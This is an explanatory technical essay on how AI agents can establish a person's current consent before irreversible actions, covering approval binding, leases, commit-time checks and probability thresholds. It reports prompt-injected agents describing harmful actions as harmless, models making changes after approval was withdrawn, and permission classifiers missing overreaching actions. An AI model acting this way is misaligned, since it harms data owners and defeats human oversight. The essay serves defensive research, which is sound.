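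**The Agent Payments Protocol**, from Google, uses signed mandates. For a specific purchase, a trusted display shows the contents of the cart and the user then signs them. For purchases made later without the user, an open mandate sets limits such as the payee and the amount. Version 0.2.0 rejected every attempt by Kodathala and colleagues to get around the signed terms. Its sample approval card was weaker. The card showed a name chosen by the merchant, while the mandate referred to the merchant's identifier, so two different payees could look the same. A total budget held only if the developer's own software added up what the agent had already spent.

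These mechanisms normally contact the person who is paying or whose account the agent is using, in this case Ana. The designer has to send the question to Ben's device instead and make the storage service require his answer as well as hers.

### What Ben saw and what he signed

Even the most secure signature is little use if Ben's phone showed him one action and signed another. For digital contracts, engineers call the remedy "what you see is what you sign". *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) adapts it to coding agents. The agent itself often writes the text of the approval request, so an agent under an attacker's control can describe a harmful command as harmless.

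Weng's consent integrity property has four conditions. A trusted component must compute the description from the actual command. The description must include every fact that matters for security, even if the command is disguised. The agent must be unable to alter the display or answer for the user. No other command may run under the approval.

No program can explain every possible command, so Weng settles for having the component mark whatever it can't explain as uninspectable and ask the user. The prototype flagged 90.0% of 1,330 known misuses of ordinary tools and let the rest, all involving tools on its trusted list, through without asking. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal uses as uninspectable, mostly because the tool wasn't on the list. A longer list would mean fewer needless prompts but more missed attacks. The guarantee also depends on the secure display and the interception of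 every command, both of which the prototype assumes.

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a more complete system for agents that use a web browser. Before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the real destination, recipient and amount from the form and ignores the label on the button. It shows these details to the user in a part of the browser that web pages can't alter, with "Deny" as the default. When the form leaves the browser, the code compares the recipient and amount with what the user approved, and stops the action if either has changed.

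Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without any confirmation, 72% with a confirmation based on the button's label, and 0% with the card. Agents completed about the same share of legitimate tasks in all three conditions (77% to 80%). But Irshad and colleagues simulated the user with a program that refused every action the card marked as risky, so the 0% shows that the card flagged the attacks that reached the confirmation step, not that people would notice the warning.

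Kodathala and colleagues tested both halves of the problem, which they call effect binding and trusted rendering. Effect binding means checking that the action executed is exactly the one that was approved. In their design, a deletion would work like this:

1. The assistant sends its delete call to a gateway on another computer.
2. The gateway turns the call into a standard description and computes its digest, a short code that in practice differs for every description.
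3. Ben's phone shows a card that the gateway made from the description.
4. If Ben approves, the phone signs a text that contains the digest.
5. The gateway checks the signature and executes the description it stored, whatever the assistant sends later.

Many current tools don't tie an approval to a specific action. Kodathala and colleagues could test eight approval mechanisms in agent software for this, and four let someone change the action after approval. Simulated attackers who substituted a different action succeeded every time when the approval wasn't tied to the original action, and never when the gateway was used.

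Binding doesn't help if Ben approves the wrong action. In a test with AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, the agent described each harmful action as the one the user wanted. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when a simulated approver saw the agent's description, and 3% when it saw the gateway's card. The card made no difference for an approver that trusted the agent's words whenever they appeared, until Kodathala and colleagues removed the agent's explanation from it, after which attacks succeeded 5% of the time.

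Showing only part of the action was also risky. In a related test, a card with just the payee and amount, as in the EU rule, let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full card. The payee and amount describe a bank transfer fairly well, but they leave out the body of an email or the contents of an archive.

Kodathala and colleagues also used 15 language models as approvers, since some products already use models this way. The models caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test material contained placeholder text. In one example, an agent added a hidden recipient to an email. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description but refused it when shown the card, which listed both recipients.

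A separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted display on the agent's own computer, as expected, because none of the tests compromised that display. The phone matters when an attacker may control the whole computer, or when somebody later needs proof of what Ben's key signed. But it doesn't guarantee that Ben saw what his key signed, because passkeys, the kind of key used here, sign a text without displaying it. He still depends on the web page that shows him the card. Repeated requests also remained a problem. Even with limits on their number, an attacker who kept asking succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with a simulated approver. None of the tests involved real people.

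Even a complete description of a call may not determine its effect. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* gives several reasons why the same approved call can do something different later, for example because a query now returns different results. If Ben approves "delete archive 42" and Ana then adds photos to the archive, the call and its digest stay the same, but the call now deletes photos Ben never agreed to delete. To prevent this, the description would have to identify the archive's contents, for example with a digest.

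### Does the model have to know, or the component that acts?

A designer could put Ben's signed answer into the assistant's context and let the model decide. By the runs definition, the model would then know that Ben's key had signed the text, because no run without the signature has the same context. But that definition doesn't account for how hard the information is to use. Checking a signature takes exact arithmetic with very large numbers, so the model would have to run a program. A model that trusted anything resembling a signature would delete the archive after reading a fake one, breaking both the plain rule and the knowledge rule.

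The gateway or the storage service can do the check instead, which moves the knowledge requirement to that component. It can be a short program with fixed instructions. It doesn't read the notes file, and no summary can replace its records. Lampson and colleagues call this arrangement fail-secure, meaning that a fault in the untrusted parts may cause a wrong refusal but never a wrong permission.

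Designers can prove that such a component follows its rules. *Agenra* (2026) describes one whose core is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The core uses up an approval before it lets the tool run. It checks that the approval exists, but not whether the person who gave it judged correctly. The proofs in *PerMIT* (2026), a system for protecting agents' memory, likewise assume that the display is accurate, and one also assumes that a user who accepts an action intends exactly that action. For the archive, a designer would have to justify those assumptions separately.

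Using a second language model to make the decision doesn't have the same advantages. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that permission checkers in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond the user's request. These checkers typically use a language model to decide whether the request covers an action. A second model that reads the same ambiguous text has no better evidence than the first, but a program that requires Ben's signature can check for it directly.

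Between these extremes, a component outside the model can limit which actions the agent's evidence can be used to authorize. In *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), software derives a contract from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material. Later information can fill gaps in the contract, such as a recipient's address, but can't add new kinds of action. No attack succeeded in 1,349 benchmark cases, and agents completed 77% of tasks on one benchmark and 83% on the other. The guarantee assumes that the information filling the gaps is authentic. If the contract allowed a deletion whenever the notes file confirmed Ben's consent, the planted line would still be enough to authorize it.

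Moving the decision out of the model can also make conditional consent harder to handle. Ben might answer, "Yes, but keep the wedding photos." A model can interpret this condition, but a gate that accepts only yes or no can't enforce it. The assistant would have to make a new request that leaves those photos out, and Ben would have to approve it.

A gate that checks each call separately can also miss the combined effect of several calls. If deleting one photo needs no approval, the assistant could empty the archive one photo at a time without needing approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes tracking how earlier actions contribute to the consequence of the next one, and reports that a monitor based on this sharply reduced the unsafe effects that agents carried out. The gate also has to control every route to the archive, including any general file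 tool that could delete the same photos.

The assistant no longer has to know what the gate requires to satisfy the consent rule, but knowing still helps. Otherwise, it may send calls that the gate will reject, or ask Ben to approve things that don't need his consent. If the gate rejects a call with the reason "Ben's signature is missing", the assistant knows whom to ask and can include the exact deletion in its request.

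## How can an agent know that consent still holds when it acts?

A signature from Ben's phone still passes every check after he has changed his mind. It proves that he consented, which stays true, but his consent can end without anything happening to the assistant.

If Ben's consent was in force at 10:00, it will always be true that it was in force at 10:00, even if he later withdraws it. But the plain rule concerns whether his consent is in force at the moment of the deletion. Unless Ben has committed himself about the future, the assistant can learn from his message only that his consent was in force at a particular earlier time.

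### What one process can know about another's changeable state

In *How processes learn*, Chandy and Misra (1985) studied processes that have no clocks and communicate only by messages. They call a fact local to a process if that process always knows whether it holds, which means that only the process's own steps can change it. If Ben can withdraw consent just by deciding to, whether his consent is in force is a fact local to Ben.

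Chandy and Misra show that no process can track another's local fact exactly at all times. The tracking process must be unsure about the fact whenever the fact changes, and the process that changes it must know at that point that the tracking process is unsure.

If Ben can withdraw his consent without telling anyone, the assistant can't know that the consent is in force. A silent withdrawal happens entirely on Ben's side, so it leaves the assistant's local state unchanged. The assistant's knowledge depends only on that state, so if it knew before the withdrawal that the consent was in force, it would still know this afterwards. But an agent can only know what is true, and by then the consent has ended. The same argument works in every run that looks the same to Ben, since he could withdraw in any of them, so he knows that the assistant is unsure.

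If Ben is always free to withdraw consent silently, the assistant never knows that his consent still holds, even if it has just asked. Better models or faster networks don't change this. The assistant can know only if Ben loses some of that freedom.

### A check that was true two seconds ago

Suppose Ben gives and withdraws consent through an approval service separate from the storage service that holds the archive. Every message takes one second to arrive, and none get lost.

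| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The assistant asks the approval service whether Ben's consent is in force |
| 10:00:01 | The approval service answers yes |
| 10:00:02 | The answer arrives, and the assistant sends the delete call |
| 10:00:02.5 | Ben withdraws his consent in the approval service |
| 10:00:03 | The storage service deletes the archive |
| 10:00:03.5 | News of the withdrawal reaches the assistant and the storage service |

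Every message was genuine and was true when it was sent, but the deletion still breaks the plain rule. Withdrawing consent at any moment between 10:00:01 and 10:00:03 would have the same result. Asking again only starts another two-second gap, and if the model spends 40 seconds planning after it gets the answer, the gap grows to 42 seconds. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

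Santos-Grueiro tested such checks with a workflow in which five language models prepared a change to a ticket, and the approval and the ticket belonged to different services. A last check before the write stopped all 15 changes when someone had already withdrawn the approval, but all 15 went through when the withdrawal came after the check. The models had already settled on the change by then, so only the order of events affected the outcome.

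Some agent software doesn't check again before acting. LangChain, a widely used framework, can pause an agent until a person approves its next call, but it then runs the call without rereading anything. In 23 test runs, the data's owner changed something during this pause that the approval depended on, and LangChain executed all 28 affected writes. A more careful model couldn't have prevented this, because the model got no turn between the change and the write.

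An agent's own actions can also invalidate an approval. In another test, each of the five models bundled two writes that a person had approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write changed the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second write no longer applied, but LangChain executed the second write every time.

### Leases and expiry dates

One solution is for Ben to commit himself for a short time. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) developed this idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a server. A lease guarantees that the server won't let anyone change the file for, say, ten seconds without the leaseholder's approval. During that time, the holder can use its copy without asking the server. To allow a change, the server must either get the holder's approval or wait for the lease to run out, so a crashed or unreachable holder delays the change by ten seconds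 at most.

With a lease on Ben's consent, the approval service would answer at 10:00:01, "Yes, and no withdrawal takes effect before 10:00:31." The lease is worth slightly less than 30 seconds to the assistant. In simplified form, Gray and Cheriton calculate

usable term = lease term − message delay − allowance for clock error.

Allowing half a second for clock error leaves 30 − 1 − 0.5 = 28.5 seconds from when the answer arrives. The delete call takes another second to reach the storage service, so the assistant must send it within 27.5 seconds.

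If Ben taps "withdraw" at 10:00:02.5, his withdrawal takes effect at 10:00:31, or earlier if the assistant confirms that it won't delete the archive. In the timeline, it can't confirm this because it has already sent the call. The confirmation and the clock each let Ben's side know that the assistant is no longer relying on his consent, as Chandy and Misra's result requires.

The guarantee depends on clocks. If the approval service's clock runs fast or the assistant's clock runs slow, the service may let a withdrawal take effect while the assistant is still relying on the lease. The opposite errors are harmless, since they only make the assistant ask again sooner than necessary.

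An expiry date alone is weaker than a lease. Gray and Cheriton contrast leases with the internet's domain name system, where a server states how long others may keep an address but can change the address in the meantime. Similarly, a yes that expires after 30 seconds limits how outdated the assistant's information can be. But if Ben can withdraw during those 30 seconds, the assistant doesn't know that his consent still holds.

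A lease lets the agent know that consent is in force by changing what counts as being in force. At 10:00:05, Ben may want to keep the archive but still be bound by what he agreed to four seconds earlier. Most people would accept that for a photo archive. But a lease would defeat the purpose of asking for consent to a medical procedure, where a patient should be able to say stop at any time.

### Single use and indivisible checks

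A single-use grant prevents an agent from acting twice on the same consent. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, Park and Sandhu describe rights that decrease with use, such as permission to print a document twice. If Ben consents to one deletion, the storage service marks the grant as used after that deletion, and nobody can use it again on an archive that Ana later restores from a backup. But a grant can sit unused for a year, so it also needs an expiry date or a check for withdrawal.

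If the storage service keeps the consent record itself, it can close the gap without binding Ben. It locks the record, reads it, deletes the archive if the record shows consent, and then releases the lock. Nothing can change the record during this operation, so a withdrawal is recorded either before it, in which case the service refuses to delete, or after it, when the withdrawal is too late. Because the recorded consent is now local to the component that acts, Chandy and Misra's limit no longer prevents that component from knowing that the recorded consent still holds when it acts.

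This guarantee applies only to the record, which may not reflect what Ben currently wants. If he phones Ana to withdraw consent and she doesn't enter the withdrawal, the record still shows his consent and the service deletes the archive.

### Which withdrawals should count?

A rule about withdrawal has to specify what Ben must do, and by when, to stop the deletion. Here are three possible rules, applied to the timeline without a lease:

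| The storage service may delete if | Deletion at 10:00:03 | Who bears the risk of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ben has made no withdrawal | forbidden | Ana, whose cleanup may have to wait |
| it has received no withdrawal | allowed | Ben, whose withdrawal may arrive too late |
| Ben made no withdrawal before 10:00:01 | allowed | Ben after that time, and Ana until then |

The rule that counts every withdrawal Ben has made protects him best, but a storage service that only exchanges messages with the approval service could never delete anything under that rule. The rule that counts only received withdrawals is easy to follow, but someone who wants the archive deleted can block Ben's withdrawal instead of forging his approval. With short leases, the approval service would have to keep renewing the permission, so blocking its messages would end the permission.

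The rule with a stated time can give both sides certainty. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that he can withdraw until 18:00. If messages take at most one second and clocks differ by at most half a second, any withdrawal made in time will have arrived by 18:00:01.5. If the storage service has received nothing by then, it knows that Ben didn't withdraw before 18:00. When messages can take arbitrarily long, receiving nothing doesn't show that Ben didn't withdraw, but the approval service can send a statement that it recorded no withdrawal before 18:00. That fact is stable, so the statement is still true if it arrives late.

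Other systems accept outdated information but limit its age. In *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing*, Krishnan, Niu and colleagues (2008) consider groups whose members read encrypted files offline. Each member's computer refreshes its copy of the membership data now and then, so someone the administrator removes can keep reading until the next refresh.

They define two requirements. Under weak stale safety, a computer may perform an action only if its latest refresh confirmed that the action was authorized. Under strong stale safety, the confirmation must come after the request and before the action:

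request < confirmation < action.

Stricter versions also limit the time between the confirmation and the action. Krishnan and colleagues consider the weak requirement risky for changes to data, because other people may use the changed data before anyone can undo the change. This is a reason to require at least the strong version for deletions. But the assistant in the timeline satisfies the strong version, with a confirmation only two seconds old, and Ben still loses the archive. Krishnan and colleagues also leave out delays in entering real-world events, such as the time between an employee's dismissal and when someone records it in the computer. Ben's phone call to Ana is subject to the same kind of delay.

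### One complete approval at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro proposes a stricter requirement called commit-time authorization. It applies at the commit point, the last moment when a system can prevent an action from having a lasting effect.

The proposal draws on 17 security advisories for faults that the developers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code have since fixed. In five, the product relied on an approval even though something the approval depended on had changed. OpenClaw, for example, ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it, and executed a queued action although the policy had since become stricter. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. A command approved for one directory also ran in another, and Claude Code installed a plugin from a different version than the one the user had pinned. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern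 OpenClaw, so they can't be used to estimate how common such faults are.

Under commit-time authorization, the component that makes the effect permanent must find one justification that meets all the conditions its policy sets:

- The approval is live and names the exact effect.
- The facts it depended on, such as the archive's version, are still current.
- Any step that had to come first, such as a backup, is complete.
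- The request matches the approved effect, which is the effect binding described earlier.
- Nobody has canceled the task or branch that the request comes from.

Every policy requires the approval and the match, but it can leave out the other conditions where they don't matter. If one justification is out of date, another complete one is enough.

The conditions must all hold for the same justification. Santos-Grueiro shows why with an example about ticket approvals, which also applies to the archive. Ben approves deleting version 7. Ana adds photos, which makes it version 8. Ben approves deleting version 8, then looks at the new photos and withdraws that approval. He doesn't bother to withdraw the old one, because version 7 no longer exists. A gate that checks each condition separately finds a live approval, the one for version 7, and an approval that names the current version, the one Ben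 withdrew. Both findings are correct, but neither approval meets both conditions, and the gate deletes photos that Ben wanted to keep.

The mistake lies in the order of two quantifiers. With J for a justification and c for a condition, the rule and the careless gate differ as follows:

rule: ∃J ∀c (J meets c)

careless gate: ∀c ∃J (J meets c)

Every signed claim names the justification it belongs to, which enforces the rule by preventing the gate from combining claims from different justifications. The mistake of combining them appears only in constructed tests, not in the advisories. But systems that assemble permission from many parts are much older than agents. *Safety and Consistency in Policy-Based Authorization Systems (Extended Version)* (Lee and Winslett, 2006) describes networks that prove someone's right of access using certified attributes collected from several parties over an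 extended period.

When the approval and the archive belong to different services, no single lock covers both. The approval service then checks the justification and issues a reservation, a single-use grant for one exact effect on one version, with an expiry time. The storage service uses it up in the same indivisible operation as the deletion. If the reservation lasts for τ and each clock is within ε of the true time, the deletion happens at most

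τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued the reservation. With τ = 1 second and ε = 0.01 seconds, that is 1.02 seconds. A withdrawal during this time doesn't stop the deletion, so the reservation works like a very short lease. For a withdrawal to take effect at once, Ben would need reservations that he can revoke, or the two services would have to commit together.

### What the proofs and the timings cover

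Santos-Grueiro proved the main guarantees in Lean. Every effect that passes through the protected component has a complete, current justification at that step, whatever the order of approvals, withdrawals and other changes. A reservation works only once and only for its own effect. Counterexamples show that the guarantee fails if the component applies an earlier decision after a withdrawal, if there is another route to the data, or if the policy omits a relevant fact.

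The proofs also assume that the services issuing approvals are honest and never reuse an identifier. The proofs cover a model of the system, but not its cryptography, its recovery from crashes or the programs that implement it.

The checks take little time. They added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy. The expiry time is harder to choose, because a longer reservation loses fewer operations but binds Ben for longer. With 16 programs working on different targets at once, about 96% of operations finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. When all 16 programs competed for the same target, only one succeeded even with a ten-second reservation, because its write changed the version that the others had approval for.

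### Do models notice when permission ends?

A check at the commit point doesn't depend on the model noticing that consent no longer holds, but a model that notices can change its plan. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks under a system prompt that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent received either no signal, a notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task with an unauthorized change when nothing blocked that change, out of 36 runs except where stated.

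| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs that used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused the other runs.

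In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, none of the models' tools could reveal the change. In the other 14, rereading the data would have revealed it, but GPT still made 8 unauthorized changes and Sonnet 9. Models that received a notice in time mostly followed it. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, however, it had sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive.

The status tool helped only when the agent used it. GPT used it in 34 runs and almost stopped making unauthorized changes. Sonnet used it in only 12, though it never ignored a notice, which suggests that it would respect a withdrawal it knew about but rarely checked for one. The tasks were synthetic and each ran once per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

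Ordinary benchmarks don't detect these failures. In three tasks from tau-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent's first change to the database. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still made the change in all 12 runs, and the official scorer counted every run as a full success because it checks only the final database.

Agents could sometimes continue the task after the unauthorized change was blocked. In a coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed a bug and then tried to publish the fix after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. With a check that covered only the code's version, all 12 attempts reached the live product. With the full check, none did. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent instead published to a test site that had its own approval and was named in the instructions as the fallback.

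### Acts that take hours or can't be undone

These methods work best when an act takes effect instantly. Suppose the archive holds 40,000 photos and deleting them takes three hours. If the agent checks only at the start, it will miss any withdrawal Ben makes during those three hours, and a lease that covers the whole job prevents him from withdrawing for that long.

Park and Sandhu extended access control to cases like this by distinguishing authorization before use from authorization during use. A system with ongoing authorization checks for revocation, continuously or at intervals, and ends the use as soon as permission is gone. They noted that ongoing authorization was rare in practice and left it to implementers to supply up-to-date information. Ongoing authorization suits an activity such as watching a film, where stopping ends what the owner objects to. If the storage service checks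 before deleting each photo and Ben withdraws consent after 90 minutes, half the archive is already gone, which may be worse for both owners than keeping or losing all of it.

A designer can often separate the slow part of an act from the permanent part. The storage service could spend three hours hiding the photos, which is reversible, and then erase them all in one short operation that checks Ben's consent again. If the service waits 30 days before erasing them, Ben can even withdraw consent by phoning Ana, as long as she enters the withdrawal within that time. But Ana's storage stays full until the photos are erased, and the task was meant to free it.

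Some acts have no such stage. Once the assistant has emailed the photos to a stranger, a later check can't undo the disclosure, and Santos-Grueiro's guarantee doesn't cover information that has already been disclosed. Ben can object only until the email is sent, and he may not know when that will be. The assistant can at least tell him in advance that it will send the photos at 18:00 and that he can withdraw his consent until then.

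## Can a probability threshold take the place of knowledge?

Someone could still steal Ben's phone or guess his secret key. If a designer counts every such run as possible, the assistant never knows that Ben consents, and the knowledge rule never allows the deletion. The threshold rule looks more practical because it requires only that consent hold with, say, 99% probability when the assistant deletes the archive. Moses's theorem doesn't cover such rules, but Zamir and Moses proved a probabilistic version of it.

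### Meeting a target while certain of failure

In the paper's main example, two agents, Alice and Bob, try to fire at the same moment, but each message between them gets lost with probability 0.1. The rule is that whenever Alice fires, Bob must fire too with probability at least 0.95. Alice sends Bob two messages and later fires whatever happens. Bob first sends Alice a "Yes" or a "No" to tell her whether he will fire, then fires if he received at least one of her messages. Both of her messages get lost 1% of the time, so the two fire together 99% of the time, which is more than the rule requires.

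| What Alice receives | Share of the times she fires | Probability that Bob fires, given what she received |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 89.1% | 1 |
| nothing | 10% | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.9% | 0 |

In the last row, Alice fires although she is certain that Bob won't. An assistant that treated consent this way would delete 9 of every 1,000 archives after reading the owner's refusal, and still satisfy a rule requiring consent for 99% of deletions. A rule that averages over all deletions allows an agent's permitted errors to fall on people who have said no. If Alice doesn't fire after a "No", the probability that Bob fires when she fires rises from 0.99 to 0.99899.

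### Average belief equals the probability of success

Zamir and Moses define an agent's degree of belief in a fact as the probability of the fact given the agent's local state. This is what the agent's information supports, whatever the agent would answer if someone asked. For the archive, their main theorem is:

P(consent holds when the assistant deletes) = the average of its degree of belief in consent when it deletes.

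In the firing example, the average is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which is how often the two fire together.

To prove the theorem, Zamir and Moses group the cases in which the agent acts by its local state. Within each group, the probability that the condition holds equals the agent's degree of belief, and the weighted average over the groups gives the overall probability. This works only if, in each local state, whether the agent acts is independent of whether the condition holds. Past-based facts, such as whether Ben's consent is in force, always meet this requirement. The theorem also assumes that the agent can tell the time and performs the action at most once per run. A designer can meet the second assumption by numbering repeated actions.

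So if an agent acts only when its degree of belief is at least 99%, the condition holds at least 99% of the times it acts. But the condition can hold that often even if the agent's degree of belief rarely reaches the threshold. Suppose 95% of owners consent and the assistant deletes every archive. For 1% of the archives, all with consenting owners, it first sees proof of consent. For the others, its degree of belief is 0.94/0.99, or about 0.9495. The assistant meets a 95% target, although its degree of belief reaches 95% in only 1% of deletions. Zamir and Moses show that this share can be arbitrarily small.

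A probability threshold can guarantee something slightly weaker than knowledge. If the condition holds with probability at least 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then the agent's degree of belief is at least 1 − ε in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the cases where it acts. With ε = 0.1, a 99% guarantee implies a degree of belief of at least 0.9 in at least 90% of those cases. If the degree of belief were below 0.9 in more than 10% of them, those cases alone would push the average doubt above 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, the most the guarantee allows. Zamir and Moses say that the agent must then "probably approximately know" that the condition holds.

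### What is a yes worth if someone may have forged it?

To apply a threshold, the assistant needs a number. Suppose Ben consents with probability 0.8, and that if he does, his yes arrives with probability 0.95. Let f be the probability that a forged yes arrives if he doesn't consent. Then by Bayes' rule

P(consent, given a yes) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × f) = 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.2f).

| How often a forged yes arrives when Ben doesn't consent | Probability of consent after a yes |
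|---|---|
| 1% | 0.997 |
| 3.8% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.88 |
| 100% | 0.79 |

In the last row, a yes is slight evidence against consent, because forged answers always arrive and genuine ones sometimes don't.

Suppose the storage service found last year that a yes was forged in 1% of the cases where the owner refused, and it therefore lets the assistant delete on a yes if the probability of consent is at least 99%. A forger who learns of this can send a yes every time the owner refuses. The assistant still calculates a probability of 0.997, but the true figure is now 0.79. Raising the threshold to 99.9% would block the forged yeses, but it would also block the genuine ones, because the assistant calculates the same probability for both. Past frequencies are a poor guide here because the forger chooses when to forge, and the threshold gives them a reason to do it more often.

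Probability theory can handle such a person if the designer doesn't assume a probability for what they will do. Zamir and Moses first fix every choice that nobody can assign a probability to, and call one such set of choices an adversary, like Halpern and Tuttle in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries* (1993). Each adversary gives a separate system with its own probabilities. The designer can then require that the threshold be met for every adversary they consider possible. If f can be anything from 0 to 1, the worst-case probability is 0.79, so a 99% rule forbids acting on a yes from this channel.

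The designer can improve the worst case by limiting a forger's chance of success. For example, the service could send a random six-digit code to Ben's phone and accept a yes only if it contains the code. A forger who can't see the phone and gets one guess succeeds with probability at most one in a million, whatever their strategy. Consent is then missing in at most about one in 3.8 million deletions.

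The designer can also drop the assumption that 80% of owners consent, since a forger may pick the archives whose owners are most likely to refuse. The designer can limit the probability of a deletion if Ben doesn't consent, instead of requiring that consent be likely after a yes. With the code, the probability of a deletion without consent is at most one in a million for every owner, including those a forger targets. This guarantee goes beyond Zamir and Moses's theorems, but it seems closer to the purpose of a consent rule.

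A forger could guess Ben's secret key, so strictly speaking the assistant never knows from a valid signature that Ben's key signed the text. A designer who says it does know has left out the runs with a lucky guess, as with the brain-in-a-vat runs, because their probability is tiny for any forger. But the one-in-a-million figure covers only guessing, not how often someone else picks up Ben's phone.

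### Small errors over thousands of actions

If each deletion has consent with probability 0.997, an agent that deletes 1,000 archives can expect to delete about three without consent. If the errors are independent, it has about a 5% chance of making none. If one forger has found a weakness that can be exploited everywhere, the errors will come all at once. To keep the chance of any wrongful deletion among 10,000 below 1%, the agent would need an error rate of about one in a million.

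No ordinary test can establish that an agent's rate of wrongful actions is below one in a million. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which three models each handled 100 customer-service cases twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. None of the models carried out a rejected action. But with 100 trials and no failures, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrongful actions still extends up to 3.7%. By the same formula, showing a rate below one in a million would take almost four million trials without a failure.

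Under the runs definition, an agent that knows each of 1,000 facts also knows that all of them are true, because each fact holds at every moment the agent can't distinguish from the present one. If the agent instead has a 99.9% degree of belief in each fact, and the facts are independent, the probability that all 1,000 are true is about 37%.

### Should the threshold depend on the stakes?

A designer may want a lower threshold for deleting a draft than for deleting an archive. Decision theory has a formula for this. If acting with consent gains G and acting without it loses L, acting has a positive expected value when

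P(consent) > L / (L + G).

With the earlier values of 10 for the storage and 100 for a deletion Ben didn't agree to, the threshold is 0.91. If the photos are irreplaceable and the loss is 10,000, the threshold rises to 0.999, and a yes that gives a 0.997 probability of consent is no longer enough.

But the formula also lowers the threshold when Ana has more to gain. If freeing the storage were worth 1,000 to her and the loss to Ben were 100, the threshold would be 0.09, and the assistant could delete the archive even with a 90% chance that Ben objects. A consent requirement is meant to prevent Ana's gain from overriding Ben's objection. The stakes can justify requiring more certainty that Ben consented, but he no longer has a veto if a large gain for Ana can justify requiring less.

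The permission checker in Codex, a real product, behaves similarly. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* reports how the checker rated 84 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, after the researchers had added the exact limits to the request. It rated 76 of them as poorly authorized. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually mentioning reversibility or small scale.

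### Where would the number come from?

The simplest source of a probability is the model's own stated confidence. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target for an agent partway through a task as the probability that the task will succeed, given everything the agent has seen so far.

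Agents have been poor at estimating whether their work is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models, since superseded, attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked the same models to estimate the probability that the finished code was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of its solutions worked. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% when 35% worked, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% when 27% worked. Asking the models to look for bugs first reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

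A designer can correct such estimates afterwards. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction nearly eliminated the average gap between stated and actual probabilities. But the model's original estimates barely distinguished its successes from its failures. In a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correction can't add information missing from the estimates, so most of the corrected figures would lie fairly close to 35%. An agent like this would rarely reach a 99% threshold, however well calibrated its estimates were. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with all three methods it compared, and concludes that the scores are useful for ranking cases but aren't probabilities until they are recalibrated.

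Recalibration also relies on future cases resembling past ones, which a forger can prevent. Predicting that an action will succeed is different from predicting that consent was given, since the archive disappears just as completely if Ben never agreed.

Another source is a classifier, a separate model that approves or blocks each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) give error rates for the one in Claude Code, and the study of authorization scope tested it independently:

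| Actions the classifier should have blocked | Share it allowed |
|---|---|
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, planted for a study | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 24 actions outside limits that the user hadn't stated | 54% |
| The same 24 actions, with the limits added to the request | 8% |

The classifier's version and underlying model also varied, but the range shows that it has no single error rate. In most of the second-row misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but mistook an earlier remark by the user for consent to the action. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

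People did much worse in the planted-command study. Of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% rejected the dangerous command, and the rate dropped from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

An error rate isn't a probability of consent either. The classifier behind the 17% figure also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If 1% of the actions it checks are unauthorized, then 99.8% of those it approves are authorized. If an attacker or an overeager agent raises the unauthorized share to half, the authorized share of approved actions falls to 85%, even though the classifier's error rates haven't changed.

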